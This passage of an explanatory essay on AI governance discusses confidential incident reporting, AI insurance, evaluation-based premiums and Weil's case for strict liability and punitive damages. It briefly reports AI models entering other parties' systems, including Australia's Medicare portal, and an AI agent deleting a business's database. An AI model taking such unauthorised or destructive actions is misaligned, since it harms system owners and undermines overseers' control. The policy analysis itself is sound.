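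A developer that can report incidents confidentially might also stop disclosing them publicly. GovAI points out that people learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, the companies involved, the companies they had breached, and government evaluators. Any safe harbour should at least require the developer to notify the owner of any system its model entered, since Australia learned only months later that a model had entered its Medicare portal.

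### Insurance

An insurer can refuse to cover an AI company, or charge it more, until the company tests its product. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, and colleagues argue that this could raise standards faster than regulation. They want insurers to require regular evaluations and attempts to provoke failures, use the scores to set premiums, and pool data on incidents. They cite the Closed Claims Project, which used records of malpractice claims to improve medical practice and helped to reduce deaths sharply.

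Most of the risk from AI agents currently falls under insurance policies that were written for other purposes and whose prices do not account for that risk. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI. In one survey of underwriters at the Lloyd's market, nearly half thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in another survey, only one in five businesses described their controls on autonomous agents as mature.

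However, insurers care only about harm that leads to claims, so insurance passes on the incentives that liability law creates, including the bad ones. In the worked example, an insurer covering a firm that hasn't studied its product expects to pay victims 1. If the firm studies the product and fits the safeguard after a bad result, average harm falls from 20 to 2, but victims now win 60% of their cases, so the insurer expects to pay 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and has no reason to offer a discount for the study. If victims could win 60% of their cases whether or not the firm had studied the product, the insurer would expect to pay 12 for the unstudied product without the safeguard and 1.2 for the studied one, and could offer a very large discount.

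Insurance should work better for a customer's own losses. A business whose AI agent deletes its database knows what happened and will file a claim, so its insurer has good reason to ask how the agent performed in tests.

The tests must also predict losses. Trout and colleagues concede that past claims are a poor guide, since the length of task that agents can complete has been doubling roughly every four months. They prefer evaluations, which test the current system. Jackson and colleagues explain that this is hard because a general-purpose model can fail in ways that nobody has listed, whereas engineers can list the ways a reactor might fail and estimate the risk of each. An insurer could end up rewarding a developer for passing a weak test, such as the single-question tests for self-harm that GPT-4o passed.

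In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that courts should hold developers strictly liable, as they do people who use dynamite, and that regulators should require insurance. Insurers would then have to cover more potential losses. Under negligence, a developer that runs the standard tests will probably escape liability even if its engineers know that the safeguards are weak. Under strict liability, it would have a reason to go beyond those tests.

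Some catastrophes would bankrupt any developer, so liability gives developers no reason to care how much worse those catastrophes become. Weil therefore wants courts to award punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a disaster was possible. If there were 1,000 such near misses for every catastrophe, a court could add a thousandth of the catastrophe's cost to the damages for each one. If there were only ten, it would have to add a tenth, which could be more than the company and its insurer could pay. Weil acknowledges that the method fails if near misses are rare. Punitive damages would also make near misses much more expensive to admit, although the ones he has in mind have injured someone who can sue.

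Weil rejects the approach the U.S. Congress took to nuclear power in 1957, when it capped the industry's liability. A cap helps ensure that victims receive something, but in his view it removes the reason to prevent the worst accidents. Trout and colleagues see a larger role for the government, because private insurers may be unable to cover the extreme cases. They suggest an insurer that the developers own together, bonds whose investors lose money after a disaster, and public backstops. A jointly owned insurer would give each developer a financial interest in how well its competitors test, because they would all pay for any member's catastrophe.
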